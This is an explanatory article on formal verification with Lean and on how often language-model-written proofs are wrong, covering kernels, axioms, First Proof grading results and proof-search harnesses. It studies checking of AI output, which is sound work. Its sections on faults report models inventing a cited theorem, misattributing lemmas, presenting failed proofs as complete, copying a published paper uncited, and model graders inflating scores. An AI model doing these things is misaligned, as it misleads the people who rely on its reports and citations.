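# Human-in-the-loop theorem proving and the formal verification of language-model output

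## What does a proof assistant check?

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows how a statement follows from things mathematicians already accept. Mathematicians write most proofs informally, in ordinary mathematical language, and other mathematicians check them by reading. A proof assistant is software that does part of this checking. Someone writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, with rules as strict as those of a programming language, and the software checks each step and rejects the proof if one breaks the rules of its logic. The best-known proof assistants are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to its reference manual, and much of the recent work that combines proof assistants with language models uses Lean.

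Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce mathematics faster than people can read it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the help of Claude, the company's model, and released it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. That is too much for any human to digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A day later the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared the proof correct. A much smaller theorem helps show what they could vouch for.

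### Why a fluent argument can be wrong

Here is an argument that the sum of two even numbers is even. Let a and b be even. Then a = 2k and b = 2k for some integer k, so a + b = 4k, which is twice 2k and therefore even.

The text reads well and its conclusion is true, but the argument is wrong. The author uses k for both numbers, which assumes that a equals b, so the argument shows only that an even number added to itself is even.

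A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation. It has learned from many proofs what a proof looks like, and a line with this slip looks almost exactly like a line without it. Developers train models to make correct steps more likely, but producing a line does not involve checking that it follows from the one before. Small error rates also add up. If a model gets 99% of steps right and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a hundred-step argument without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

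People make such mistakes too, and readers miss them. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours suffice for any flat map, and according to Gonthier's *Formal Proof*, it took ten years to spot the error. Since nobody can check every result they need, mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this the "trust bottleneck". A model's output lacks even that kind of reputation. But in a formal language, the slip with the letter k produces an error message whether a person or a model made it.

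### The even-numbers theorem in Lean

A correct informal proof is only slightly longer. Let a and b be even integers. Then a = s + s for some integer s, and b = t + t for some integer t, possibly a different one. Then a + b = (s + s) + (t + t) = (s + t) + (s + t). This is an integer added to itself, so a + b is even.

ZIB's *tech getting started* (2024), a tutorial for newcomers to Lean, uses the same theorem. With the import line brought up to date and some names changed, the formal statement is:

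```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens
    (a b : ℤ) (h₁ : Even a) (h₂ : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

The symbol ℤ stands for the integers. `h₁` is a name for the hypothesis that a is even, `h₂` a name for the hypothesis that b is even, and the conclusion comes after the colon: a + b is even. Everything before `:=` belongs to the formal statement, and so do the definitions it depends on, above all the definition of `Even`. The proof should come after `by`. For now there is only `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. If the user puts the cursor in front of it, Lean displays what is available and what remains to be shown:

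```
a b : ℤ
h₁ : Even a
h₂ : Even b
⊢ Even (a + b)
```

The line that begins with ⊢ is the goal. The user now replaces `sorry` with commands that transform this goal until nothing remains. A slightly simplified version of the tutorial's proof has five of them:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens
    (a b : ℤ) (h₁ : Even a) (h₂ : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := h₁
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := h₂
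  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

These commands are tactics. The first `obtain` unpacks the hypothesis that a is even into a number s and the fact `hs`, that a = s + s; the second does the same for b and yields t. `use s + t` proposes s + t as the number whose double is a + b, and the goal becomes a + b = s + t + (s + t). `rw` uses the two facts to replace a and b, which turns the left side into s + s + (t + t). `ring` then proves the remaining equation by algebra. Mathematics in Lean's *Introduction* explains `use`, `rw` and `ring` on a very similar theorem about products.

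The faulty argument uses 2k as the number whose double is a + b, which here means writing `use s + s`. After the rewriting, the goal is s + s + (t + t) = s + s + (s + s), which `ring` cannot prove because s and t are not assumed to be equal. Lean reports an unsolved goal and the proof fails.

### What the kernel does

Each tactic in these five lines is a program that builds part of a proof term, a single expression in Lean's core logic. The lines themselves don't reach the kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether a proof follows the rules. According to the current Lean manual, the kernel only checks proof terms.

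Proof terms treat a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof as an object of that type. Gonthier explains this for Coq using modus ponens. If f is a proof that A implies B, and x is a proof of A, then f applied to x is a proof of B. To check this inference, a program only needs to check that x has the type f expects.

For the even-numbers theorem, the core of the term is a pair consisting of the number s + t and a proof that a + b equals (s + t) + (s + t). The kernel checks that s + t is an integer, works out which equation the proof establishes, unfolds the definition of `Even` to find the equation the statement requires, and compares the two. If they agree, it accepts the theorem.

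Tactics may be large and clever, and may even have bugs. If `ring` produced a bad term, the kernel would reject it. Tens of thousands of lines of code around the kernel may therefore contain mistakes without causing a false theorem to be accepted. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* gives this principle its usual name, the de Bruijn criterion. The kernel may contain mistakes too, so people write independent checkers, which are separate programs that check the proof again. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete one for the current generation of Lean.

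Axioms are statements that the system accepts without proof. Lean has three that are part of ordinary mathematics: two statements that imply each other are equal, one may pick an element from any nonempty collection, and when things are grouped by a relation, related things belong to the same group. Users may add their own axioms, and the kernel accepts those without proof too, even if they are false. Lean's *Axioms* gives an example in which a user declares a false statement as an axiom and then proves, in one line, that 2 = 5. The kernel is correct to accept this proof, because 2 = 5 does follow from the false axiom.

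`sorry` works by the same mechanism. It invokes a special axiom that proves anything, which is convenient while a proof is being written, but a result that depends on `sorry` is unproved. The dependence can be hard to see. If the even-numbers theorem used an auxiliary lemma whose proof was `sorry`, Lean's editor would still show the blue double check marks of a finished proof beside the theorem, according to the manual's chapter on validating proofs. The command `#print axioms sum_of_evens` lists every axiom that the theorem uses, directly or through other results. Any axiom on the list besides the three standard ones needs an explanation.

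The example also leans on Mathlib, the shared library that the first line of the file imports. The definition of `Even` comes from there. LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Group.Even* reproduces the source: `Even a` means that a = r + r for some r. The theorem itself is in the library as well, so a user who knows this can replace the five tactics by one:

```lean
  exact h₁.add h₂
```

Mathlib's contributors proved that the product of two squares is a square, and an automatic translation from multiplication to addition supplies this lemma about even numbers. By 2026 the library held about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, according to *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*. A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to count: the kernel, the axioms, the definitions in the statement and the set-up in which the check runs. Every library theorem or definition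 that a proof uses either belongs to this base or rests on it.

### Four questions

When the kernel accepts the even-numbers theorem, it has checked that the formal proof proves the formal statement. Someone who wants to rely on the result may also need to check three things that the kernel cannot.

A proof assistant does not check *statement faithfulness*, which is whether a formal statement means the same as the informal claim. If we replace ℤ by ℝ in the theorem, so that a and b are real numbers, the five tactics still work and the kernel still accepts the result. But the theorem is now trivial, because any real number a equals a/2 + a/2 and so every real number is even under Mathlib's definition. The theorem's name is unchanged, so someone who read only the name would have no reason to suspect a problem. Lean's manual also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the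 theorem means, and every check it recommends, even the strictest, assumes that a person has got the statement right.

*Argument faithfulness* means that the formal proof follows the reasoning of the written argument rather than replacing it with another. Suppose a language model writes the faulty argument with the single letter k and attaches the one-line Lean proof from the library. The kernel correctly accepts the Lean proof, and the theorem is true, but the written argument is still wrong, and a student who learns from it learns a mistake.

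A proof assistant does not check whether a theorem's premises hold in the world. If a shopkeeper has two crates that each hold an even number of bottles, it follows from the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even that the total is even. But the shopkeeper has to count the bottles to know that each crate holds an even number. Whether the premises hold is rarely in question in pure mathematics, but it comes up constantly with programs, which run on real machines, and with arguments about medicine or law.

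The Riemann Hypothesis shows that checking a proof and checking its statement are separate tasks. The Lean and Mathlib organisations certified that "both the statement and the proof" are correct, in a joint declaration quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). For the proof, they relied on Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also found that the main theorems use only the three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). For the statement, the checkers compared Alpöge's theorem with the version in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written that version before there was a proof that could have tempted anyone to bend it.

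The written argument has weaker support. Alpöge published a four-page note alongside the code and acknowledged that some of his descriptions may need correction, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The Lean check does not cover those descriptions. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof. People can therefore be very confident that the hypothesis is true without being able to explain why.

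### From Automath to language models

N. G. de Bruijn began Automath, one of the first systems for checking mathematics by computer, in 1967, and in the 1970s L. S. van Benthem Jutting used it to formalise a whole textbook on the construction of the real numbers. In the same decade Robin Milner's group built LCF, which introduced the design in which every deduction must pass through a small kernel. One of the best-known theorems checked by such a system is the four-colour theorem. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 with a computer program that went through an enormous number of cases, and no reader could check the program as one checks a page of text. In 2000 Gonthier set out to prove formally that part of a later version of the program was correct. He succeeded, but he then had to ask whether the specification, the formal description of what the program was supposed to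 do, was itself correct. He saw no way to settle this except to formalise the entire theorem in Coq, which took until 2005.

The Kepler conjecture concerns the densest way to pack equal balls, and Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998, again with heavy use of computers. The referees became strongly convinced that the proof was essentially correct but could not certify all of it, so in 2003 Hales announced a project to prove the conjecture formally. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) describe the result in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*. They built the formal proof in the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle, working from a blueprint, a human-readable plan that splits the proof into lemmas and links each one to its formal version. They corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. The blueprint differs from the 1998 proof in many places, including how it divides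 space, so they say they cannot claim to have verified the original proof. The most serious mistake they report was in the original proof, in a step called the main estimate, and it needed a published correction.

In both cases the mathematics was some years old by the time anyone formalised it, whereas the Liquid Tensor Experiment dealt with a recent proof. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked the Lean community to check a proof of his own. Nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, and about half a year later the volunteers could tell him that his argument held up. Language models entered the field at about the same time. In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained one, GPT-f, to write proofs for Metamath, a small proof assistant. Lean FRO's *About* dates LeanDojo, a set of tools for training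 models to prove theorems in Lean, to 2023, and AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to 2024.

### Why formal proof was rare

For most of this history very few mathematicians wrote formal proofs, because doing so took too much labour. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told Spektrum that formalising a single page of a textbook takes several days or even weeks, even when the library already has every concept on the page. A formal proof has to include the steps that an informal proof leaves to a trained reader, or call on a tactic or lemma that supplies them. The ratio of the formal proof's length to the informal proof's length is called the de Bruijn factor.

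When a concept is missing from the library, someone must first define it and prove its basic properties. Hales and colleagues organised their blueprint around a small number of concepts to limit this work, but the account of their project still has 22 authors. Finished proofs also needed upkeep, because early versions of Lean were not compatible with one another and a theorem from one version could break in the next, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Even recently, proving a classical result in Lean could take a large effort. Volunteers had been working at weekends on a proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become less frequent among larger numbers. Participants at a June 2025 workshop finished it after working eight hours a day for five days, according to the Simons Foundation.

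All this effort usually just confirmed something that the mathematician's colleagues already believed, so most mathematicians declined to make it.

According to the blog Computational Complexity, nobody needs to write Lean by hand any more now that models can write it, and Anthropic's complete formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 "hardly caused a stir". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates that the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof are probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written. One reader of the Computational Complexity post objected that people who do not know Lean do not know what they have formalised, since it is easy to make a mistake in a definition or theorem statement.

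## How often are model-written informal proofs wrong, and who notices?

Measuring how often models get informal proofs wrong requires problems whose solutions the models cannot look up and readers who can tell a correct argument from a plausible one. Both are hard to find. As late as February 2026, most tests used contest questions, which *First Proof* (2026) calls an artificial domain that does not reflect how research mathematicians work.

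### From olympiad problems to research problems

In July 2025 the website MathArena tested five public models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek R1, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. None of them wrote a completely correct solution to any problem, according to a Scientific American opinion piece that Today Headline reposted. Right after the contest, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their unreleased models had solved five of the six problems. The olympiad's president said his organisation could not validate their methods or tell whether people had helped.

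The best evidence on research mathematics comes from First Proof, an exercise in which mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not published. It has had three batches of ten problems each. The first, in February 2026, was not formally graded. Public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, confidently offered proofs for all ten problems, and experts found that two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

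For the second batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited thirty referees. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and combine the results. Two or three specialists read each anonymised proof and chose one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. Revisions counted as minor if a competent mathematician could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. Of the 39 proofs, 5 were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, 3 needed major revisions and 19 were rejected, so 44% passed if the first two grades count as a pass.

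The third batch, in October, used a scale from −1 to 1, and a proof counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. A wrong proof could lose points, while a blank or openly partial answer scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that this scoring takes into account the burden of reading wrong proofs, and that a "correct" proof may still have small, easily repaired errors. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the scores of all five systems.

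| Batch | Who graded | Proofs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Mathematicians in informal discussion | Public models 2 of 10 |
| June 2026 | Two or three referees per proof | ProofCouncil 6 of 9, UCLA Moonshot Harness 5 of 10, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro 5 of 10, Momus 1 of 10 |
| October 2026 | Two or three referees per proof | ProofCouncil 9 of 10, GPT-6 Astra 7 of 10, MerLean 4 of 10, Siege 3 of 10, Humanize 0 of 10 |

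The October systems together solved 23 out of a possible 50, or 46%. This was no higher than the rate in June, but the entrants had changed. OpenAI's own model went from five to seven, while Humanize, the first entrant built on a model that anyone can download, got nothing right. I would therefore not quote any single figure as the error rate of "AI proofs".

The problems were also unusual. Before the second batch, the contributors tried their problems on several strong models with a thirty-minute limit, and those models solved none of the ten that the organisers then used. That should make the failure rate higher than on everyday lemmas. But each problem had a known solution of at most eight pages (twelve in October), whereas an open problem may have no short solution. Models do better on easier material, though not uniformly. In *QEDBench* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, human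 graders gave Gemini 3.0 Pro an average of 0.91, but in graph theory they gave GPT-5 Pro 0.74 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.50.

### What the faults look like

The referees of the second batch repeatedly saw proofs that went through the routine parts in meticulous detail but hurried over the hardest step. This can mislead readers, because detail is normally a sign that the author has been careful throughout.

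Problem 8 concerned matroids, structures that generalise linear independence. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's submission was mostly clear and covered the easy material at length. The crucial step had only one vague paragraph, which incorrectly stated that standard arguments were enough and cited several important works unrelated to that claim.

A misused theorem can be harder to spot. Problem 5 asked whether a certain random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. The same model cited a real result that holds almost everywhere, meaning outside a negligible set of points, but applied it as if it held everywhere. The difference between the two was the whole difficulty of the problem. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to pinpoint the error.

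In problem 4, set by Larry Guth of MIT, the model quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of one of Guth's earlier papers. The paper contains no such theorem. Given the invented theorem, the rest of the proof was trivial. In problem 3, the model attributed a lemma to sources that do not contain it. Even a slightly weaker version of that lemma would imply a form of an open conjecture.

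Some systems tried to prove false statements. Problem 1 asked whether a structure with certain properties exists. It does, but Momus chose the wrong answer and submitted an argument that it does not. This fault would probably be at least as common when a user asks for a proof of a false claim, because the request gives the system no chance to choose the right answer, but First Proof did not test this.

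The prompt may also affect whether a model discloses gaps in its proof. OpenAI's prompt told ChatGPT 5.5 Pro not to return until it had a complete proof, and its failed answer to problem 5 was presented as complete and unconditional. Two other systems also failed on this problem, but their answers disclosed gaps in the arguments. We can't tell from this whether the prompt caused the difference.

### Experts, model graders and self-criticism

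The referees in June mostly agreed with one another. Where the editors report a disagreement, it is usually about how serious a proof's flaws were. On one proof for problem 1, one referee wanted minor revisions and the other called it essentially flawless. On one for problem 8, the referees debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. In neither case did they disagree about whether the proof should pass. *RMA* (2026) had its own experts grade solutions to First Proof problems. For the first batch, it reports a solution as correct or incorrect only if all its experts agree, and otherwise as inconclusive.

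These studies treat the experts' verdict as the truth, so they cannot measure how often the experts are wrong, even when referees agree. In the first batch, OpenAI announced, based on expert feedback, that at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct, and later raised this to six. But according to The Sociable, other mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. Harvard FAS reported that the organisers found some solutions from that batch nearly impossible to vet. Expert reading is also scarce, and grading 39 proofs took thirty specialists meeting in person.

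Models are far cheaper graders than humans, but they may be too generous. *QEDBench* compared their scores with those of human graders and found that four of the model judges inflated scores, by up to 0.18 for the mildest of the four and 0.36 for the worst, Llama 4 Maverick. An error of 0.36 is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst averages quoted above from the same study.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) set models the harder task of finding the particular errors that First Proof's referees had found. Its test set has 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed, with 24 known errors in total. Recall is the share of those errors that a model finds, and precision is the share of the errors it reports that match a known one. The design is sensible, but the test set is small. It has only three correct proofs, so rejecting just one of them would raise the share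 of correct proofs rejected from zero to a third.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the AI systems that caught more errors also tended to raise more issues overall. Researchers planted 100 errors in ten scientific papers and ran them through versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and two paid reviewing services. Some of the extra issues may have been real faults that nobody planted, but a person has to read all of them to find out. The papers were not mathematical proofs, so the result applies only loosely to model-written proofs.

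Test designers have started to build in precautions. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) has four models from different companies review each submission separately, and tells them to judge the argument as written, without filling in a missing lemma. A grader strong enough to supply a missing step may otherwise not notice that it is missing. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) warns its grading model that the AI reviews attached to a submission may be wrong. Some automatic grades don't assess the argument. For the results *Continual Graph Memory* reports for its own system on the third batch, a second model only compared the system's answers with the published ones. The faulty proof about even numbers from the previous section would pass that check.

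A model can also criticise its own work. Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, ran two copies of GPT-5 that differed only in their instructions. One wrote a proof, and the other either accepted it or rejected it and identified where it failed. After a rejection, the first copy tried again, up to a fixed number of rounds. Once the second copy accepted a proof, the first translated it into Lean, and a person compared the formal statement with the original. According to the abstract, the method solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems and almost a third of 66 open conjectures. A notice above the abstract says that none of the proofs should yet be taken as correct, even though the second copy had accepted them, because the formalisation was taking much longer than expected.

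Checking seems to help when there is enough of it. ProofCouncil, which uses GPT-6 Astra together with models from Anthropic and Google, solved nine problems, while Astra alone solved seven. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and Astra alone cost $36, according to First Proof (2026). Part of the gain may come from making more attempts rather than from catching errors. MerLean also used Astra but solved only four problems, so a harness around a good model doesn't guarantee better answers.

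Self-criticism is perhaps most useful when it makes a system decline to answer. OpenAI's olympiad model gave no answer to the sixth problem, and Scientific American reported that the OpenAI team saw this as progress against made-up answers. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five of the ten problems in October. Of the five proofs it submitted, three were correct and two did not pass the referees. According to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, an AI system gave the Oxford mathematician Marc Lackenby a proof for a problem in group theory and identified a gap in it, which he was able to fill.

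### Why a good grader can still mislead

Suppose that a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are correct and 900 are wrong. Even a grader that accepts 90% of the correct proofs and only 10% of the wrong ones would accept 90 of each, so half of the proofs it accepts would be wrong.

In general, let p be the share of proofs that are correct, a the share of correct proofs that the grader accepts, and b the share of wrong proofs that it accepts. Then the share of accepted proofs that are wrong is

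(1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If half of the proofs are correct to begin with, only 10% of the proofs the same grader accepts are wrong. To judge how far to trust an accepted proof, a reader therefore needs to know both the grader's accuracy and how often the model is right on problems of that difficulty. For open problems, how often the model is right is usually unknown.

In the first example, getting the grader to accept fewer wrong proofs helps more than getting it to accept more correct ones. If it accepted every correct proof, 47% of the accepted proofs would still be wrong. If instead it accepted only 1% of the wrong proofs, rather than 10%, that figure would drop to 9%. A proof assistant is attractive because it can accept very few wrong proofs, at least for the question of whether the formal proof follows the rules.

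A second grader would also help. If it had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, 81 correct and 9 wrong proofs would pass both graders, so only a tenth of the proofs that passed would be wrong. But a grader adds little if it makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the proof, and models may well make the same mistakes. The mathematician who wrote the Scientific American piece had asked several models a question about infinite-dimensional categories, and every one made the same subtle mistake.

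Letting a model retry until a grader accepts its proof also raises the chance that a wrong proof is accepted. If the model cannot prove a theorem, every attempt is wrong. If the grader has a 10% chance of accepting each wrong attempt, and its judgements are independent, the chance that it accepts one within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

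About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release of AI-written math papers had a Lean proof, according to the repository as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The two figures don't quite match, perhaps because they count different things. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers. It said some results without a Lean proof could contain errors, and promised to fix these quickly and keep the earlier versions public. It had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians on how to release the work, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI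 Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

The first errors emerged within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying hypotheses. Fakti.bg says that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, but a later Infobae article, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

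These 17 manuscripts, about 2% of the release, are only those in which somebody had found a reason to make a change. They don't establish the error rate, because few people had read much of the material. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about those without a Lean proof.

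Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. This would help outsiders estimate p in the formula above. A model that solves a few hundred problems out of 4,000 has had thousands of chances to write a wrong proof, and how many wrong proofs reached the repository depends on how well OpenAI filtered them. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought the company should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

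### The case for informal checking

Even OpenAI, which had every reason to want its results believed, did not have Lean proofs for most of them. Informal checking needs only a competent reader, and it works in subjects where the formal library lacks the definitions a theorem needs. Having a model read a proof costs little. Even at the error rates above, it can be useful for finding mistakes for the author to fix, since a false alarm wastes some time but does not put a false theorem into circulation. Some mistakes are quick to check once someone thinks of the right test. Momus's answer to problem 4 contained two inequalities that a referee refuted by changing the scale. Doubling every length multiplies one side by 16 and the other by 32, so neither inequality can hold at every size.

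The proofs have also become much better. In July 2025 the public models that MathArena tested could not completely solve a single olympiad problem. By October 2026 a public model was solving seven out of ten research problems for $36, and at least one system had correctly solved each problem in that batch. If the share of correct proofs, p, rises, more of the proofs that the same imperfect graders accept will be correct. If nine out of ten proofs were correct, about 1% of those accepted by the grader in the example would be wrong.

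An expert can also identify what is worth keeping in a failed proof. One referee thought that ProofCouncil's answer to problem 10 took the right approach and that a specialist could repair it in two days to a week. Experts can notice problems unrelated to correctness, too. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 2 followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz without citing it, in parts line by line and with the same terminology and letter labels. The proof was correct, so a proof assistant could have accepted a formal version of it. Both referees noticed the copying, and the editors wrote that a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's paper at once.

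## How does a language model produce a proof that the checker accepts?

Language models make mistakes in Lean too. They get theorem names wrong, leave out steps and try tactics that don't work. But Lean can usually report such a mistake quickly and with little computation, and the model can then try again. Nearly every system that writes formal proofs relies on this loop.

### Propose, check, revise

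The model receives a formal statement and proposes a single tactic, a whole proof or an auxiliary lemma. The harness around the model runs the proposal in Lean. If Lean rejects it, the harness sends the error message back to the model. If Lean accepts part of a proof, the harness sends back the goals that remain. The model then makes a new proposal. This repeats until the kernel accepts a proof without `sorry` or the budget runs out.

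Stoskopf (2026), in *From Chatbot to Proof Agent*, a summer-school lecture, gives a small example. If x and y are real numbers with x² + y² = 2, then xy ≤ 1. A model might first propose `linarith`, a tactic that proves inequalities by adding up multiples of known ones. This fails, because nothing connects xy to the hypothesis. The informal proof supplies the connection: (x − y)² is never negative, so 2xy ≤ x² + y² = 2. In the next round the model can pass this fact to `nlinarith`, a stronger tactic that also handles products:

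```lean
theorem product_le_one (x y : ℝ)
    (hxy : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 2) :
    x * y ≤ 1 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]
```

The kernel accepts this proof.

The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to record what failed and decide how much of that record to show the model. On long tasks, according to Stoskopf, a model may still retry a failed strategy, switch back and forth between two versions of a file, or drift into solving a different problem.

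### Searching one step at a time

The oldest method asks the model for one proof step at a time. Several steps may be possible at each point, so the possible proofs form a tree. With eight candidates per step, the tree has about a billion ten-step branches, so the harness has to choose which to explore.

GPT-f, OpenAI's 2020 prover for Metamath, scored each branch of its search by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model had assigned to the branch's steps, and explored the highest-scoring branch first. A branch whose two steps had probabilities of 50% and 40% would come before a branch with a single step at 10%. The search dropped steps that Metamath rejected as invalid. In the final evaluation, GPT-f ran 32 independent searches for each theorem.

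A likely step doesn't necessarily bring the proof closer to completion. *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (Hou, 2026) describes a prover for Isabelle that ranks branches by how many subgoals remain. The model suggests three to eight commands at a time. The harness adds each command and then `sorry` to the steps Isabelle has already accepted, so that Isabelle can check the new step before the proof is complete. The harness keeps a fixed number of the best branches and discards duplicates. After several rounds without progress, it raises the model's temperature to make the suggestions more varied.

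Counting subgoals makes a proof by cases look like a step backwards, because it first turns one goal into two, even if both new goals are easy. Hou's prover partly makes up for this by adding standard commands for induction and case analysis when the search is stuck. Hou reports that the prover, which runs on a laptop, proves some lemmas that Sledgehammer, Isabelle's main automatic tool, fails to prove.

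AlphaProof searched for Lean proofs on a much larger scale. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, while a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem.

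### Writing whole proofs and repairing them

A model can also write the entire proof at once. The simplest harness samples many proofs of the same theorem and keeps any that Lean accepts. This is easy to run in parallel, but no attempt makes use of the errors in the others. Alternatively, the harness can prompt the model with its failed proof and Lean's messages to get a corrected version.

In *Tool-Assisted Multi-Turn Theorem Proving with LLMs*, Gupta, Limperg and Ghai compared the two approaches by testing a small model, Qwen3-8B, on miniF2F, a set of contest problems in formal languages. The model had up to eight turns per problem and received Lean's errors after each. Without further training, it solved 6% of the problems. After training on 120,000 complete proofs, it solved 38.9%, but it hardly used the feedback, and eight independent attempts worked better than eight turns.

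The researchers then trained the model on proofs that grow over several turns and on 27,000 examples of errors and their corrections, which raised the score to 50.4%. Eight turns now solved more problems than 32 independent attempts by any version they tested, but only if the model saw just its latest attempt and Lean's reply. With this shorter history, the score was 58.6%. The researchers think the latest attempt contains everything the model needs for a correction and that a long history may make correction harder.

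Feedback therefore helped only after the model had learned to use it. Combining the two approaches worked best, and four parallel eight-turn runs solved 68.9% of the problems. Larger models may not need this training, since the researchers saw that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model that knew little Lean, could make some use of feedback.

### From a sketch to lemmas

A plan helps with longer proofs. In the sketch method, the model first works out an informal argument and splits it into lemmas. It writes the lemmas in Lean with `sorry` in place of their proofs, then uses them in a short proof of the theorem. Once Lean accepts this sketch, the system tries to prove each lemma separately.

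Stoskopf's lecture includes a small problem from the 1988 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. A composite number is a product ab of two integers that are both at least 2. The problem is to show that every composite number equals xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive integers x, y and z. Setting z = 1 gives xy + x + y + 1, which is (x + 1)(y + 1), so we want x + 1 = a and y + 1 = b.

Suppose that a model has this idea but makes a sign error and sets x = a + 1 and y = b + 1. Its sketch might look like this:

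```lean
theorem composite_form (a b : ℤ) (ha : 2 ≤ a) (hb : 2 ≤ b) :
    ∃ x y z : ℤ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      a * b = x * y + x * z + y * z + 1 := by
  have hx : 0 < a + 1 := by sorry
  have hy : 0 < b + 1 := by sorry
  have h : a * b =
      (a + 1) * (b + 1) + (a + 1) * 1 + (b + 1) * 1 + 1 := by sorry
  exact ⟨a + 1, b + 1, 1, hx, hy, by norm_num, h⟩
```

The last line correctly derives the theorem from the three lemmas, so Lean accepts the sketch with a warning about `sorry`. The system then tries to prove the lemmas. `omega`, a tactic for integer arithmetic, proves `hx` and `hy`. But `ring` fails on `h`, and no other tactic would succeed, because `h` is false. If a and b are both 2, the left side is 4 and the right side is 16.

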